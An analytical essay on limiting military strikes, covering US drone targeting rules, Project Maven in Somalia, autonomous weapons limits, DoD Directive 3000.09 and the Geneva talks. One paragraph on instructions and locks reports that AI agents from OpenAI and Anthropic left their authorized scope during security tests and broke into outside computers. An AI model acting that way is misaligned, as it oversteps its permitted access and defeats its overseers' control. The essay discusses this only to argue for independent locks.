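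Under the Obama administration's rules, a plan could cover people whose names nobody knew. The agency had to list the types of target that would qualify, describe how it would nominate them and explain why attacks on known individuals weren't enough. One example in the rules is a vehicle carrying a homemade bomb. When the government released the rules, The Intercept (2016) connected this part of them to "signature strikes", in which American forces attacked people without knowing who they were. NDTV reported that once Obama had approved a plan, the CIA or the military could strike a senior suspect without his further approval, unless the suspect was an American citizen. Changing an approved plan required the same review as writing a new one.

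President Donald Trump replaced these rules in October 2017. The White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017) let agencies propose "a persistent campaign of direct action". Each proposal had to name a target or set of targets, the level of officer who could approve a strike, the expected tempo and the duration. But a proposal no longer had to distinguish known leaders from other targets, and agencies could ask for exceptions to the standards. According to Gulf News, commanders in the field had latitude as long as a strike fitted the approved principles. The main document contains only the "near certainty" standard for avoiding civilian harm, but the New York Times reported in 2021 that the exceptions for some countries kept that standard for women and children and required only "reasonable certainty" for civilian men.

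President Joe Biden suspended the 2017 rules after he took office and replaced them in October 2022. The White House (2022) told Congress that the new review would check whether each proposed target was lawful and whether attacking it served American policy. Attacks also needed the local government's consent or another basis in international law. The New York Times reported that Biden had to personally approve adding a suspect to the list of people American forces could attack. This partly restored approval of individual targets, but each approval covered a named person for months rather than a single strike.

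In February 2025 the second Trump administration loosened the rules again. CBS News reported that Hegseth had signed a directive giving commanders more freedom to approve strikes and raids outside conventional battlefields and widening the range of people they could attack. The policy is known mainly through press reports. Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism later examined 884 American and coalition air operations from 2007 to May 2025. Operations in the first months of Trump's second term had killed 2.3 civilians for every combatant, the highest ratio under any president in the study, according to Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*. The journalists attributed this to the rules governing who could approve strikes and how much civilian harm commanders could accept. That is plausible, but a few months contain few strikes, so a handful can dominate the ratio.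 The Pentagon has since accepted that two attacks in Yemen in 2025 killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026).

Across the first three sets of rules, changes to where the rules applied often mattered more than changes to how carefully commanders had to act. The 2013 and 2022 rules covered only places outside "areas of active hostilities", and the president decided which areas those were. He could therefore exempt a whole region without changing the text of the rules.

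### Somalia and the arrival of Maven

In March 2017, Trump gave part of Somalia a designation that loosened the rules for American strikes there. American forces had been attacking al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group, in the country for years. Commanders no longer needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and lower-ranking officers could now approve strikes. General Thomas Waldhauser, then head of Africa Command, said the looser rules let the military attack targets more quickly, according to The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*.

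The range of people who could be attacked also seems to have widened. The Intercept (2019) reported that Donald Bolduc, a retired general who had commanded American special forces in Africa, told Amnesty International that, as he understood it, people in the designated areas could be lawful targets based on their age, sex, location and proximity to al-Shabaab. By that definition, a farmer of military age who lived near al-Shabaab could qualify. Bolduc left his post less than three months after the designation, and Africa Command disputed his description. But a man who had worked on the strikes gave The Continent a similar account. He said he usually had to meet five conditions before a strike in Afghanistan, such as the absence of civilians, but fewer in Africa, and that he had never worked out what was permitted in Somalia.

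Project Maven's first image-recognition models reached an American base in Somalia in December 2017, nine months after the designation. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for Airwars, which tracks civilian harm from air strikes, compared the two years before that month with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the main figures, summarizing the version that The Intercept published. The deaths per strike are total deaths divided by the number of strikes.

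| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to American forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier average of 0.39 civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect strikes that were deadlier on average. Even this second change is uncertain, because the difference between one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) and one in five of 153 (about 31) could easily have arisen by chance.

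The study cannot show how much of the rise came from the software and how much from the rules. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), Shabibi writes that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is "nigh impossible" because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. The "before" period also includes nine months of looser rules, which further weakens the comparison. Splitting the four years into three periods, with breaks at March and December 2017, would show whether strikes had started to rise before Maven arrived. The headline of the Airwars version, that the introduction of AI "saw increased civilian harm", is true but easy to misread. Shabibi's more careful claim, that the data give no sign that AI reduced harm, is fair. Palantir replied that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians, but offered no figures for Somalia.

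Later strikes provide a rough test of whether software was the main cause of changes in the number of strikes. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 48 American strikes in Somalia in Obama's eight years (6 a year), 219 in Trump's first four (55 a year), 51 in Biden's four (13 a year), and at least 190 in the first year and a half of Trump's second term (more than 120 a year). The rate fell by three-quarters under Biden, who had stricter views, even though Maven did not get worse between 2021 and 2025. This suggests that software was not the main cause. The evidence is only suggestive, because Trump withdrew most American troops from Somalia just before he left office, which would also have reduced strikes, and a new campaign against the local branch of Islamic State added to them in 2025.

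However, the rules and the software probably amplified each other's effects. Software that nominates targets faster only lengthens the queue if a leader must approve each one, but once leaders have approved a class, every additional match can become a strike. Leaders who widen a class should therefore ask how quickly their staffs can now find targets that fit it.

Better data would settle more of this, and Central Command has shown that disclosure is possible. In February 2024 its chief technology officer said that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify targets for particular strikes in Iraq and Syria. The Pentagon later admitted that these strikes had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as a 20-year-old student. According to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026), Africa Command announced at least 104 strikes in Somalia between January and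 the end of November 2026, but it stopped publishing estimates of casualties and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

### Missiles into Russia

Reserving a category of strikes for a leader's approval can also block nearly all of them. In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Pentagon had for months kept Ukraine from firing ATACMS, American ballistic missiles with a range of about 300 kilometres, at targets inside Russia. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, had set up a review that gave Hegseth the final say on each use. Ukraine had asked at least once and been refused. The review also covered Storm Shadow, a British and French missile that relied on American targeting data.

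In October the Journal reported that the authority had moved from Hegseth to Grynkewich, the general who had explained the faster tempo in Yemen and now commanded American forces in Europe. Ukraine had just fired Storm Shadow missiles at an explosives plant in Russia's Bryansk region. Trump called the report false and said the United States had nothing to do with the missiles.

This category would be easy to administer. People can recognize a long-range missile that will cross the Russian border without software, and Ukraine had few enough of these missiles that a defense secretary could review every request. The decision was also clearly political, since the strikes risked escalation with a nuclear power while Trump was trying to arrange a settlement. Rumsfeld had much the same formal power over strikes in Iraq, but he approved everything and Hegseth approved little or nothing, because the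 two men wanted different things. When the authority passed to a general, the effective policy seems to have changed too, though the list of reserved targets did not.

As in Kosovo, planners had reason to stop proposing targets they expected to be rejected, so the review probably prevented more strikes than it refused. A government that firmly opposes certain strikes would do better to prohibit them in writing, so its ally can plan around the prohibition.

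### What gets past the filter

A reserved category is harder to apply when someone must pick out its members from hundreds of other nominations. If a staff produces 1,000 nominations a day, 30 of them politically sensitive, and a filter (a program, officers or both) catches 95 percent of the sensitive ones, it misses an average of 1.5 a day. Over 40 days, about the length of the American bombing of Iran in spring 2026, 60 sensitive targets would go ahead without any political leader hearing of them.

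The filter will also flag some ordinary targets. If it wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 970, that adds about 19, and leaders receive roughly 48 targets a day. That is twice the 24 that a president could judge in two hours. The backlog would grow by 24 a day and exceed 900 by the end of the 40 days.

Adjusting the filter trades one problem for the other, as these three settings show.

| Sensitive targets caught | Ordinary targets wrongly flagged | Missed in 40 days | Sent to leaders each day |
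|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 0.5 percent | 240 | 29 |
| 95 percent | 2 percent | 60 | 48 |
| 99 percent | 10 percent | 12 | 127 |

Even at the loosest setting, leaders receive more than 24 targets a day. Aides could remove the false alarms, but at 95 percent that would still leave 28.5 real ones. The remaining remedy is to reduce the number of sensitive targets, and the best way to do that is to group similar targets into classes. If ten of the 30 are bridges along the same frontier, a leader can decide on them with one rule, and the daily number falls to 20. Leaders could work out what that rule should be by making a few individual decisions early in a war.

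The leaders would probably have approved most of the 60 missed targets anyway. If they refuse one sensitive target in ten, they would have stopped about six of the 60 strikes. If they refuse none, as in 2003, catching the 60 would have changed nothing unless they had also asked for a smaller bomb or a different hour. But one mistaken strike on an embassy was enough to cause a crisis with China, so six strikes would be serious if any of them resembled it.

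These figures are also too optimistic, because they treat misses as random. Filters repeatedly miss the same kinds of target. A program that looks up hospitals in a database will catch every listed hospital but none of the unlisted ones. A filter might catch 95 percent of known sensitive sites in testing and still miss every building whose use has changed since its data was last updated.

### The right class and the wrong building

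That was the mistake at Minab, where the records listed the school as a facility of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. Such facilities are a defensible class of target for a government at war with Iran. The no-strike list could have helped only if someone had added the school after the wall went up. Approving a class does nothing to correct a wrong label, and it removes the small chance that someone more senior will notice the error.

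Classes of people are more prone to error than classes of buildings. Observers can soon tell a bridge from a power station, but they have to judge whether a man belongs to al-Shabaab from reports, associations and guesses about his behavior. A mistake can also go uncorrected after he is killed. A Pentagon document obtained by The Intercept (2019) showed that Africa Command had recorded 14 allegations of civilian casualties in Somalia in 2018 and had judged two of them credible. The document and a former commander's remarks suggested that the command might be counting all men of military age whom it killed as combatants. If so, the class would look accurate even if many of the men killed were civilians.

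One partial solution is to define the class by evidence of what a target does rather than what it resembles. "A truck that has just fired a rocket" leaves far less room for error than "men near a known militant". A narrower definition will miss some real militants, and political leaders should decide how many they are willing to miss, since they will also be responsible for civilians killed by mistake.

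### Permitted strikes that add up

A commander can attack only targets in an approved class and still change the war in ways its leaders never chose. Suppose nine bridges cross the river and each fits the class in the table above. The commander would be allowed to destroy all nine in two weeks, leaving farmers unable to reach any market and peacekeepers with no way south. The leaders approved attacks on bridges without considering the loss of every bridge. The same could happen with electrical substations, where losing one does little harm but losing many can cut a city's power.

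The obvious reply is a cumulative cap, which allows strikes under the class until they reach a set total, then requires leaders to decide whether to continue. For the bridges, the cap might be four of the nine. For civilian harm, it would be a number of expected or reported deaths. Suppose strikes under a set of classes are forecast to kill an average of half a civilian each. At 220 strikes a day, the pace in Iran in early April 2026, the forecast comes to 110 deaths a day and 4,400 in 40 days, though no single strike looks remarkable. A cap of 500 expected deaths would require leaders to decide again on the fifth day.

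Israel briefly had a cumulative cap, the best known of recent years. On 8 October 2023, the Times investigation found, the high command limited the number of civilians whom strikes in Gaza could endanger to 500 a day in total, a level that few people outside the Israeli military would call restrictive. Military officials described the limit as a precaution. Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, told the newspaper that mid-ranking officers might read it as a quota to fill. The command removed the limit two days after setting it, and officers could then approve as many strikes as they considered lawful.

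Schmitt's worry was partly about the design. A daily allowance that resets at midnight encourages officers to use up what is left. A running total over the whole campaign, or over the past 14 days, gives them less reason to hurry. It would also help to describe the number as a point at which leaders must look again, since an officer who reaches it has neither succeeded nor failed.

It is harder to decide whether the cap should count forecast deaths or actual ones. Forecasts are available at once, but they can be badly wrong. The estimate for the party headquarters in Belgrade was far too high, and nobody who believed that the school in Minab was a naval building would have forecast more than 150 dead. Reports of actual deaths catch such errors, but they arrive late and often come from an enemy who has good reason to exaggerate because he wants the bombing to stop. An enemy might also put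 civilians near his launchers to use up the allowance. A cap should therefore count both, and when either total reaches the limit, leaders should promptly decide what to do, without an automatic ceasefire. Defense against incoming missiles should be exempt from the cap.

Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, would go further. He objects that no American rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm, even as Maven shortens the path from data to strike. The war with Iran supports his complaint, since American forces struck thousands more targets after Minab before anyone published a finding about what went wrong there. Trump could have continued the war under such a rule, but a senior official would have had to ask whether other targets on the list rested on equally old records.

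The attempts to kill Iraqi leaders in 2003 would have suited a cap even better. An order that suspended the class after ten failures would have ended those strikes 40 attempts earlier, and Human Rights Watch argued that the military should have reassessed the whole group of targets long before the fiftieth. But the cap would have worked only if someone had known that the first ten had failed. A senior official at Central Command told the investigators that the process for assessing damage was "broken" and couldn't keep up with the battle. After the bombing on 7 April, Pentagon officials admitted that they didn't know who had been in the building, and the following month Vice President Dick Cheney still said he thought they had killed Hussein.

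## What limits can be set on weapons that select and engage targets themselves?

With a preapproved class and a cap, an officer still decides whether each target qualifies, but nobody makes that decision when an autonomous weapon attacks. Once activated, the weapon compares what its sensors detect with a stored description of its targets. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activated it may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. Political leaders therefore have to use their judgment beforehand, by limiting the weapon's targets, area, time, number of attacks and conditions. Together these limits make up its autonomy envelope.

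### The parts of an envelope

Suppose a commander sends a group of drones to circle the imaginary bridge and dive on military trucks. The table compares their envelope with that of the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that many warships carry as a last defense against missiles. The figures for the drones are illustrative.

| Part | Drones over the bridge | Phalanx on a warship |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Military trucks, never people on foot | Fast objects heading for the ship |
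| Area | The bridge and two kilometres of road on either side | About 1.5 kilometres around the ship |
| Duration | One hour, between ten at night and three in the morning | As long as the captain leaves it in automatic mode |
| Number of engagements | Two trucks, then ask again | Until the magazine is empty, after about 20 seconds of firing |
| Weapon effect | A warhead that destroys one vehicle | Small-caliber rounds |
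| Certainty required | A close match on two different sensors | A radar track with the right speed and heading |
| If the link fails | Stop attacking and fly home | No remote link to lose, since the crew is aboard |
| Conditions for stopping | A bus on the span, or an order | A crew member switches it off |

Older weapons can be tightly limited in some ways and loosely in others. Dean Korsak, a retired Air Force officer, told Schogol that a landmine can't tell friend from foe and is difficult to recall. A mine stays in one place and explodes only once, but almost any target can set it off, and it may stay active for decades.

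An envelope resembles a preapproved target class, except that a machine has to measure every limit in it. An officer can infer from several reports that a bridge carried army supplies last week. A drone overhead detects shapes, heat and movement. It can check its distance from the frontier and the time of night, but it can't tell whether the man driving an army truck is a soldier or a farmer who bought it secondhand.

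A required level of certainty is easy to misread because the share of wrong choices also depends on the proportion of vehicles that are civilian. Suppose the drones' software recognizes 95 percent of military trucks and mistakes 5 percent of civilian trucks for military ones. If 200 trucks cross during the day and ten are military, the software will pick out nine or ten military trucks and about as many civilian ones, so about half of its choices will be wrong. If only 20 trucks cross at night and ten are military, about one choice in 20 will be wrong, though the software is equally accurate. Leaders who want fewer mistakes may therefore gain more by restricting the hours and the area than by asking for a better program, and they can do so without understanding the program.

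### Seconds to decide at sea

A missile flying just above the waves at 300 metres a second may come over a ship's radar horizon about 25 kilometres away, which gives the crew roughly 80 seconds before impact. The Phalanx gun can hit it only in the last five seconds. The crew decides beforehand whether to put the gun in automatic mode, in which it searches, tracks and fires by itself.

This is about the best case for an autonomous weapon, because very little apart from a missile approaches a warship so fast and so low, and the area around the ship is usually empty water. Even so, the gun has hit friendly ships and aircraft. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the American frigate Jarrett had its Phalanx in automatic mode when the nearby battleship Missouri released chaff, a cloud of reflective strips that confuses radar. The gun fired at the chaff, and four rounds hit the Missouri without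 injuring anyone. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American plane that was towing a practice target, after an officer gave the order to fire too early. Both airmen ejected safely.

Aegis, the radar and missile system on larger American warships, reaches far beyond the horizon, into airspace that airliners may be using. Paul Scharre, who led the working group behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, describes its controls in *Army of None* (2018). The crew writes rules that define a threat by features such as speed, altitude and heading. The captain then chooses how much the system does by itself, from leaving every shot to the crew to firing at anything that meets the rules unless someone intervenes. A separate key switch can block all firing.

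Requiring a person to approve each engagement offers little protection when that person is frightened and has no time to check. In the worst Aegis disaster, on 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner while fighting Iranian gunboats, killing all 290 people aboard. The system's data correctly showed the plane climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending toward them, and the captain, who had a few minutes to decide, gave the order to fire.

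### Patriots in 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a battery of the Patriot, a ground-based American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, shot down a British Tornado near the Kuwaiti border. The plane was returning from a mission, and both crew members were killed. The system had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the plane had not responded to the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in what they believed was self-defense.

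The British inquiry, which reported in 2004, found that the criteria for recognizing anti-radiation missiles were too broad, because they covered missiles from all over the world when they should have been based on the threat from Iraq. The battery also lacked its full communications equipment, so its crew had a poor picture of which aircraft were nearby. The inquiry thought that with a better picture the crew would probably have recognized the Tornado as friendly.

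The next day another Patriot's radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot took it for an enemy radar and fired a missile at it. On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down an American Navy Hornet, this time after classifying it as a ballistic missile, and killed its pilot. According to Scharre, the launchers had been on standby, and an officer ordered the crew to make them ready, expecting to decide later whether to fire. But the system was in automatic mode, and it fired as soon as it could.

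In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed the Patriot's performance. It counted about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft and nine engagements of Iraqi missiles. Patriots also shot down two coalition aircraft, so nearly one in five of their 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft. The loss rate per flight was only about one in 20,000, but most of those flights never went near a Patriot. This is the problem of the 200 trucks on a larger scale. The board said that designers had built the system's largely automatic procedures for heavy missile attacks and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control.

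Iraq's air force did not fly during the invasion, so every aircraft a Patriot crew saw was likely to be friendly. A defense secretary couldn't have known that the criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were too broad, but he could have asked what the batteries would do about aircraft when the enemy had none in the air, and somebody would have had to find out. Asking might have saved the Tornado. It is less clear that it would have saved the Hornet, because nobody would have turned off the defense against ballistic missiles, which Iraq was firing.

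### Eisenhower's advance authority

Long before computers fired missiles, leaders had to decide what should happen when there was no time to ask them. In the 1950s Soviet bombers could have reached the United States within hours, and one bomb on Washington could have killed the president before he gave an order. The Air Force was also acquiring a nuclear-armed rocket to destroy incoming bombers. The rocket would have been useless if pilots had to wait for approval from the White House.

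In May 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower signed an authorization that let certain senior commanders use nuclear weapons without asking him. It applied only when time and circumstances clearly left no room for a decision by the president or someone empowered to act for him. These situations included an attack on the United States by air or sea, an attack on major American forces abroad, and retaliation after a nuclear attack on the country. The authority lasted only until commanders could reach the president, and the text warned them not to assume it because of an accident or misinformation. Eisenhower worried that someone lower in the chain of command might do something foolish. The public learned of the arrangement decades later, when the government declassified the documents.

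In 1961 the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned President John Kennedy that a subordinate commander who faced a large Soviet attack and couldn't reach the president could start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Kennedy left this delegated authority in place anyway, because withdrawing it would have made the country less able to respond if an attack cut off Washington.

Peter Feaver called this difficulty the "always/never" problem in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). Leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when they give a legitimate order and never to go off without one, but measures that serve one aim tend to weaken the other. Giving more commanders the authority to fire makes a response more certain and an unauthorized launch more likely, while strict central control does the reverse.

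The same problem arises in deciding what an autonomous weapon should do when it loses contact with its operator. If the drones over the bridge stop attacking, an enemy with a jammer can protect every truck, but if they continue, nobody can call them back. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes the link to an operator as the weakness that most drones share, and electronic warfare in Ukraine has made that a strong argument for drones that find targets on their own. A government could compromise by letting them continue only against a target that a person had already chosen, or only in an area without civilians.

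Eisenhower's generals had an advantage over any automatic system because they could use information that nobody had thought to put in their orders. In October 1960 an American warning radar in Greenland reported what looked like a massive Soviet missile attack. By the usual account, a senior officer at the air defense headquarters asked where Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was and learned that he was in New York, which made an attack that day seem unlikely. The radar had in fact detected the moon rising over Norway.

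### What the American directive requires

The main American rules on autonomous weapons are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. It listed lost communications, software errors and enemy cyberattacks among the possible causes of failure, according to the Federation of American Scientists. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) describes the January 2023 edition as the first major update.

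 The update kept the central requirement that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

American policy doesn't prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). It also doesn't require a human in the loop. Officials often cite such a rule, but Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, lists it among the myths about the policy. Under the policy, human judgment means that a person assesses the situation and decides how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which can then operate by itself (Congressional Research Service, 2026). People therefore exercise that judgment when they set the limits within which the weapon operates.

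The directive requires designers to build some of these limits into the weapon. It must complete its engagements within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator. An earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* adds that testers must check that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts. Weapons that attack only targets an operator has picked must not choose new ones if they lose contact with the operator.

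Some autonomous weapons also need approval from two under secretaries, who are political appointees, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, before formal development and again before the military fields them. Supervised systems that target equipment to defend ships and bases from sudden attacks, such as the Phalanx, are exempt, but the drones over the bridge would not be.

 The exemption covers only weapons that fire at objects, such as incoming missiles, and not at people.

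It is unclear whether the review has ever stopped a weapon. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or officials had granted waivers, which the deputy secretary of defense can do for most of the review in cases of "urgent military need". *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, objects to the waiver and to the lack of a definition for an "appropriate" level of judgment. The waiver is defensible in an emergency, but a government that is losing a war is likely to classify most of its weapons requests as urgent.

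The directive also leaves out mines and software for cyberattacks, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). A larger gap is that the reviews approve a type of weapon, not its use in a particular war. Officials could approve truck-hunting drones after tests in a desert, and a commander could later send them to a road full of refugees. Commanders must follow the law and their rules of engagement, but nothing in the review requires a political leader to reconsider the limits on a weapon's use when it is sent somewhere new.

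### A directive under revision

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon doesn't seem to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest available to the public.

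Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth that same June that he was worried about a hurried rewrite. Gallego (2026) said the existing procedures ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within a geographic limit and allow people to terminate them. He asked what would protect troops and allies if a revision cut testing or curtailed human judgment. A yearly review is sensible for technology that changes this quickly, but it also gives each administration a regular chance to loosen the limits. A Senate committee has proposed writing some of those limits into law (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

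According to Bloomberg, whose reporters read the unpublished text, the April 2026 targeting doctrine foresees AI initiating actions while people monitor it. It also says that fast wars and adversaries' AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". That passage is in a chapter on the future and does not itself authorize anything. The doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, calls for clear ethical guidelines without supplying any, and leaves commanders responsible for the results.

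A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. That may describe current practice with decision-support systems, but the directive doesn't require it.

The doctrine's argument is the same as Eisenhower's, that there will be no time to ask for approval. This is convincing for a ship under missile attack but much weaker for bridges and barracks, which don't move. A military that adopts full autonomy because some engagements take seconds should have to show that the engagements it automates are that short.

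CSIS analysts want the new directive to cover software as well as munitions. They argue that a program that assigns targets to hundreds of drones is itself an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets without an operator. This is a good point, because 50 drones could each stay within their limits while one program sends all of them to the same town. But the analysts would include any military program whose actions "can lead to a kill", which might cover a tool that schedules fuel deliveries. They also want the Pentagon to adopt autonomy faster, partly because Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems", but earlier in the same article they write that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone.

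### The Red Cross and the Geneva conference

The International Committee of the Red Cross, the guardian of the laws of war, has the clearest proposal for international limits. Since 2021 it has urged governments to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't predict and those that target human beings. It would limit the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, and restrict the area, duration and scale of their use. It would allow them only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, and only if people can supervise them and intervene in time. These rules would probably allow the Phalanx at sea, but they would rule out the drones over the bridge because farmers use it too.

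Governments discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Before the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, an expert group agreed on elements of a possible instrument but did not decide whether it would be binding. The conference ended early on 21 November with a mandate to develop an instrument over the next two years and recommend its legal status. The UN secretary general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling the result a "significant achievement". The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity.

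About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A month earlier, in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations.

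Existing law applies to autonomous weapons, and an attack on a market is illegal whatever weapon carries it out. A treaty would add specific limits and some assurance that an enemy had accepted the same ones. Compliance would be hard to verify, because drones that look identical can run different software. A government that finds the Red Cross limits sensible can adopt them for its own forces now, though the two-year mandate delays any promise by others to do the same.

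### Four mistakes or two

The Red Cross wants people to be able to step in "in time", which is a demanding requirement. Suppose a weapon engages two targets a minute and a fault in its recognition software makes every engagement a mistake. If its supervisors need two minutes to notice and stop it, it makes four wrong engagements. A cap of two engagements, after which the weapon must wait for a person to renew its authority, would halve that number.

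Without a cap, the number of mistakes is the rate of engagement multiplied by the delay, and nobody can guarantee how long the delay will be. If the supervisors need two hours, the weapon makes 240 wrong engagements. With the cap, it still makes two. But a renewal helps only if the person first checks what the weapon has hit, and people tend to go along with the machine here too.

The example assumes one weapon, but thirty weapons with the same software will probably make the same mistake at the same moment. That means 120 wrong engagements in two minutes, or 60 if each weapon has its own cap of two. A cap of two shared by the whole group would be far better, but the weapons would have to communicate to keep count, and jamming could prevent that. The simplest solution is to send fewer weapons. A drone that destroys itself in its attack can make only one wrong engagement, so the number launched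 also limits the number of mistakes.

If a ship's gun had to stop after engaging two of 20 incoming missiles, the other 18 would get through. Leaders should therefore limit weapons like the Phalanx by target type and area. They should use low caps on the number of targets for weapons that hunt vehicles on land, where waiting for renewed approval usually means only that a truck gets away.

The June memorandum from the White House calls for "controllable" AI systems, which it defines as allowing people to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it as needed. By that definition the weapon in the example is controllable even without a cap, because its supervisors stop it after four mistakes. But the monitoring may not happen. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, and three didn't know whether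 anyone would continuously monitor theirs after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Without monitoring, though, nobody can know whether the delay is two minutes or two hours.

### Instructions and locks

A limit can be an instruction to the software that chooses the targets, or a lock that works whatever that software does. An instruction might be a setting, a rule in the code or, with newer systems, a sentence in plain English. A lock might be a timer that disables the fuse after an hour, or a separate circuit that keeps the warhead from arming outside a set area. Existing locks include the Phalanx's magazine, which limits the number of shots, and the key on an Aegis ship, which can block all firing.

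Instructions fail when the software misjudges the situation they refer to. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado acted within its rules, which allowed the crew to fire at anti-radiation missiles, because the software had classified the plane as one. Tightening the rule to say "never fire at friendly aircraft" would not have helped, because the system would have applied it to the same wrong classification. A lock on the area where a weapon can fire, or on the number of engagements, still holds when the classification is wrong.

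AI agents that plan their own steps can also fail by finding a route to a goal that their instructions were supposed to rule out. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had left their authorized scope during security tests and broken into outside organizations' computers. These agents were not weapons, and the testers had sometimes set up the barriers badly. A drone that only matches shapes to a list won't search for a way around its orders. But the Pentagon plans to use agents in targeting, and its officials shouldn't treat a written instruction to stay within limits as proof that an agent will.

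Engineers can build locks for area, duration, number and weapon effect, but not for target type or certainty, because those limits depend on the software correctly recognizing, for example, a military truck. These are the limits that matter most to civilians nearby, so leaders have to compensate with the ones they can lock. If they doubt that a program can tell military trucks from civilian ones, they can confine it to a road that civilians have left.

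A lock also needs a source of information separate from the software's. Suppose the software strays outside its area on one flight in 100, and the lock fails on one flight in 100. If the failures are unrelated, both occur on one flight in 10,000. If both rely on the same satellite positioning signal, an enemy who fakes that signal defeats both. The checks that failed to identify the Chinese Embassy had the same flaw, since they all used one set of records.

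Nuclear weapons are an example of how locks can limit a weapon's use and how people can undo those locks. Members of a congressional committee who toured NATO bases in 1960 found allied aircraft carrying American nuclear bombs, with little more than an American sentry to prevent their use. In 1962 Kennedy ordered locks that would stop anyone from arming the American nuclear weapons in Europe without a code. Until then the United States had relied largely on instructions to the people who handled the weapons.

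Someone still has to control the code. Under the White House memorandum, no company may be able to disable an AI system the military depends on. That rules out locks that only the manufacturer can operate, so the government must hold the key. Within the government, it makes sense for whoever sets a limit to hold its key. A ship's captain needs the key to the Phalanx. The operating area for drones near a neutral frontier could stay locked until a minister's office releases a new one.

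Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that for years the Air Force set the unlocking code for its Minuteman nuclear missiles to eight zeros to avoid delaying a launch. The Air Force has denied it. If Blair was right, officers had put the ability to launch quickly ahead of protection against an unauthorized launch, and the presidents who relied on the lock didn't know.

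## Can political leaders limit the pace of strikes?

A campaign can move faster than anyone can check it, even if every strike fits an approved class and every weapon stays within the limits set on its autonomy. Leaders who want more time for checks can set a tempo limit, a rule that caps the pace of strikes or requires a minimum interval or a pause for review. The rules in this table are illustrative.

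| Form | What the order might require | Use in war |
|---|---|---|
| Daily cap | No more than 200 targets a day | Vietnam, and briefly Gaza |
| Minimum interval | No attack on a building until 24 hours after its nomination | Proposed for AI-assisted targeting |
| Decision between phases | No attacks beyond air defenses until the cabinet agrees | Kosovo |
| Automatic pause | Attacks on similar targets stop for 48 hours after one kills more than 50 civilians | Proposed, though leaders have ordered pauses case by case |

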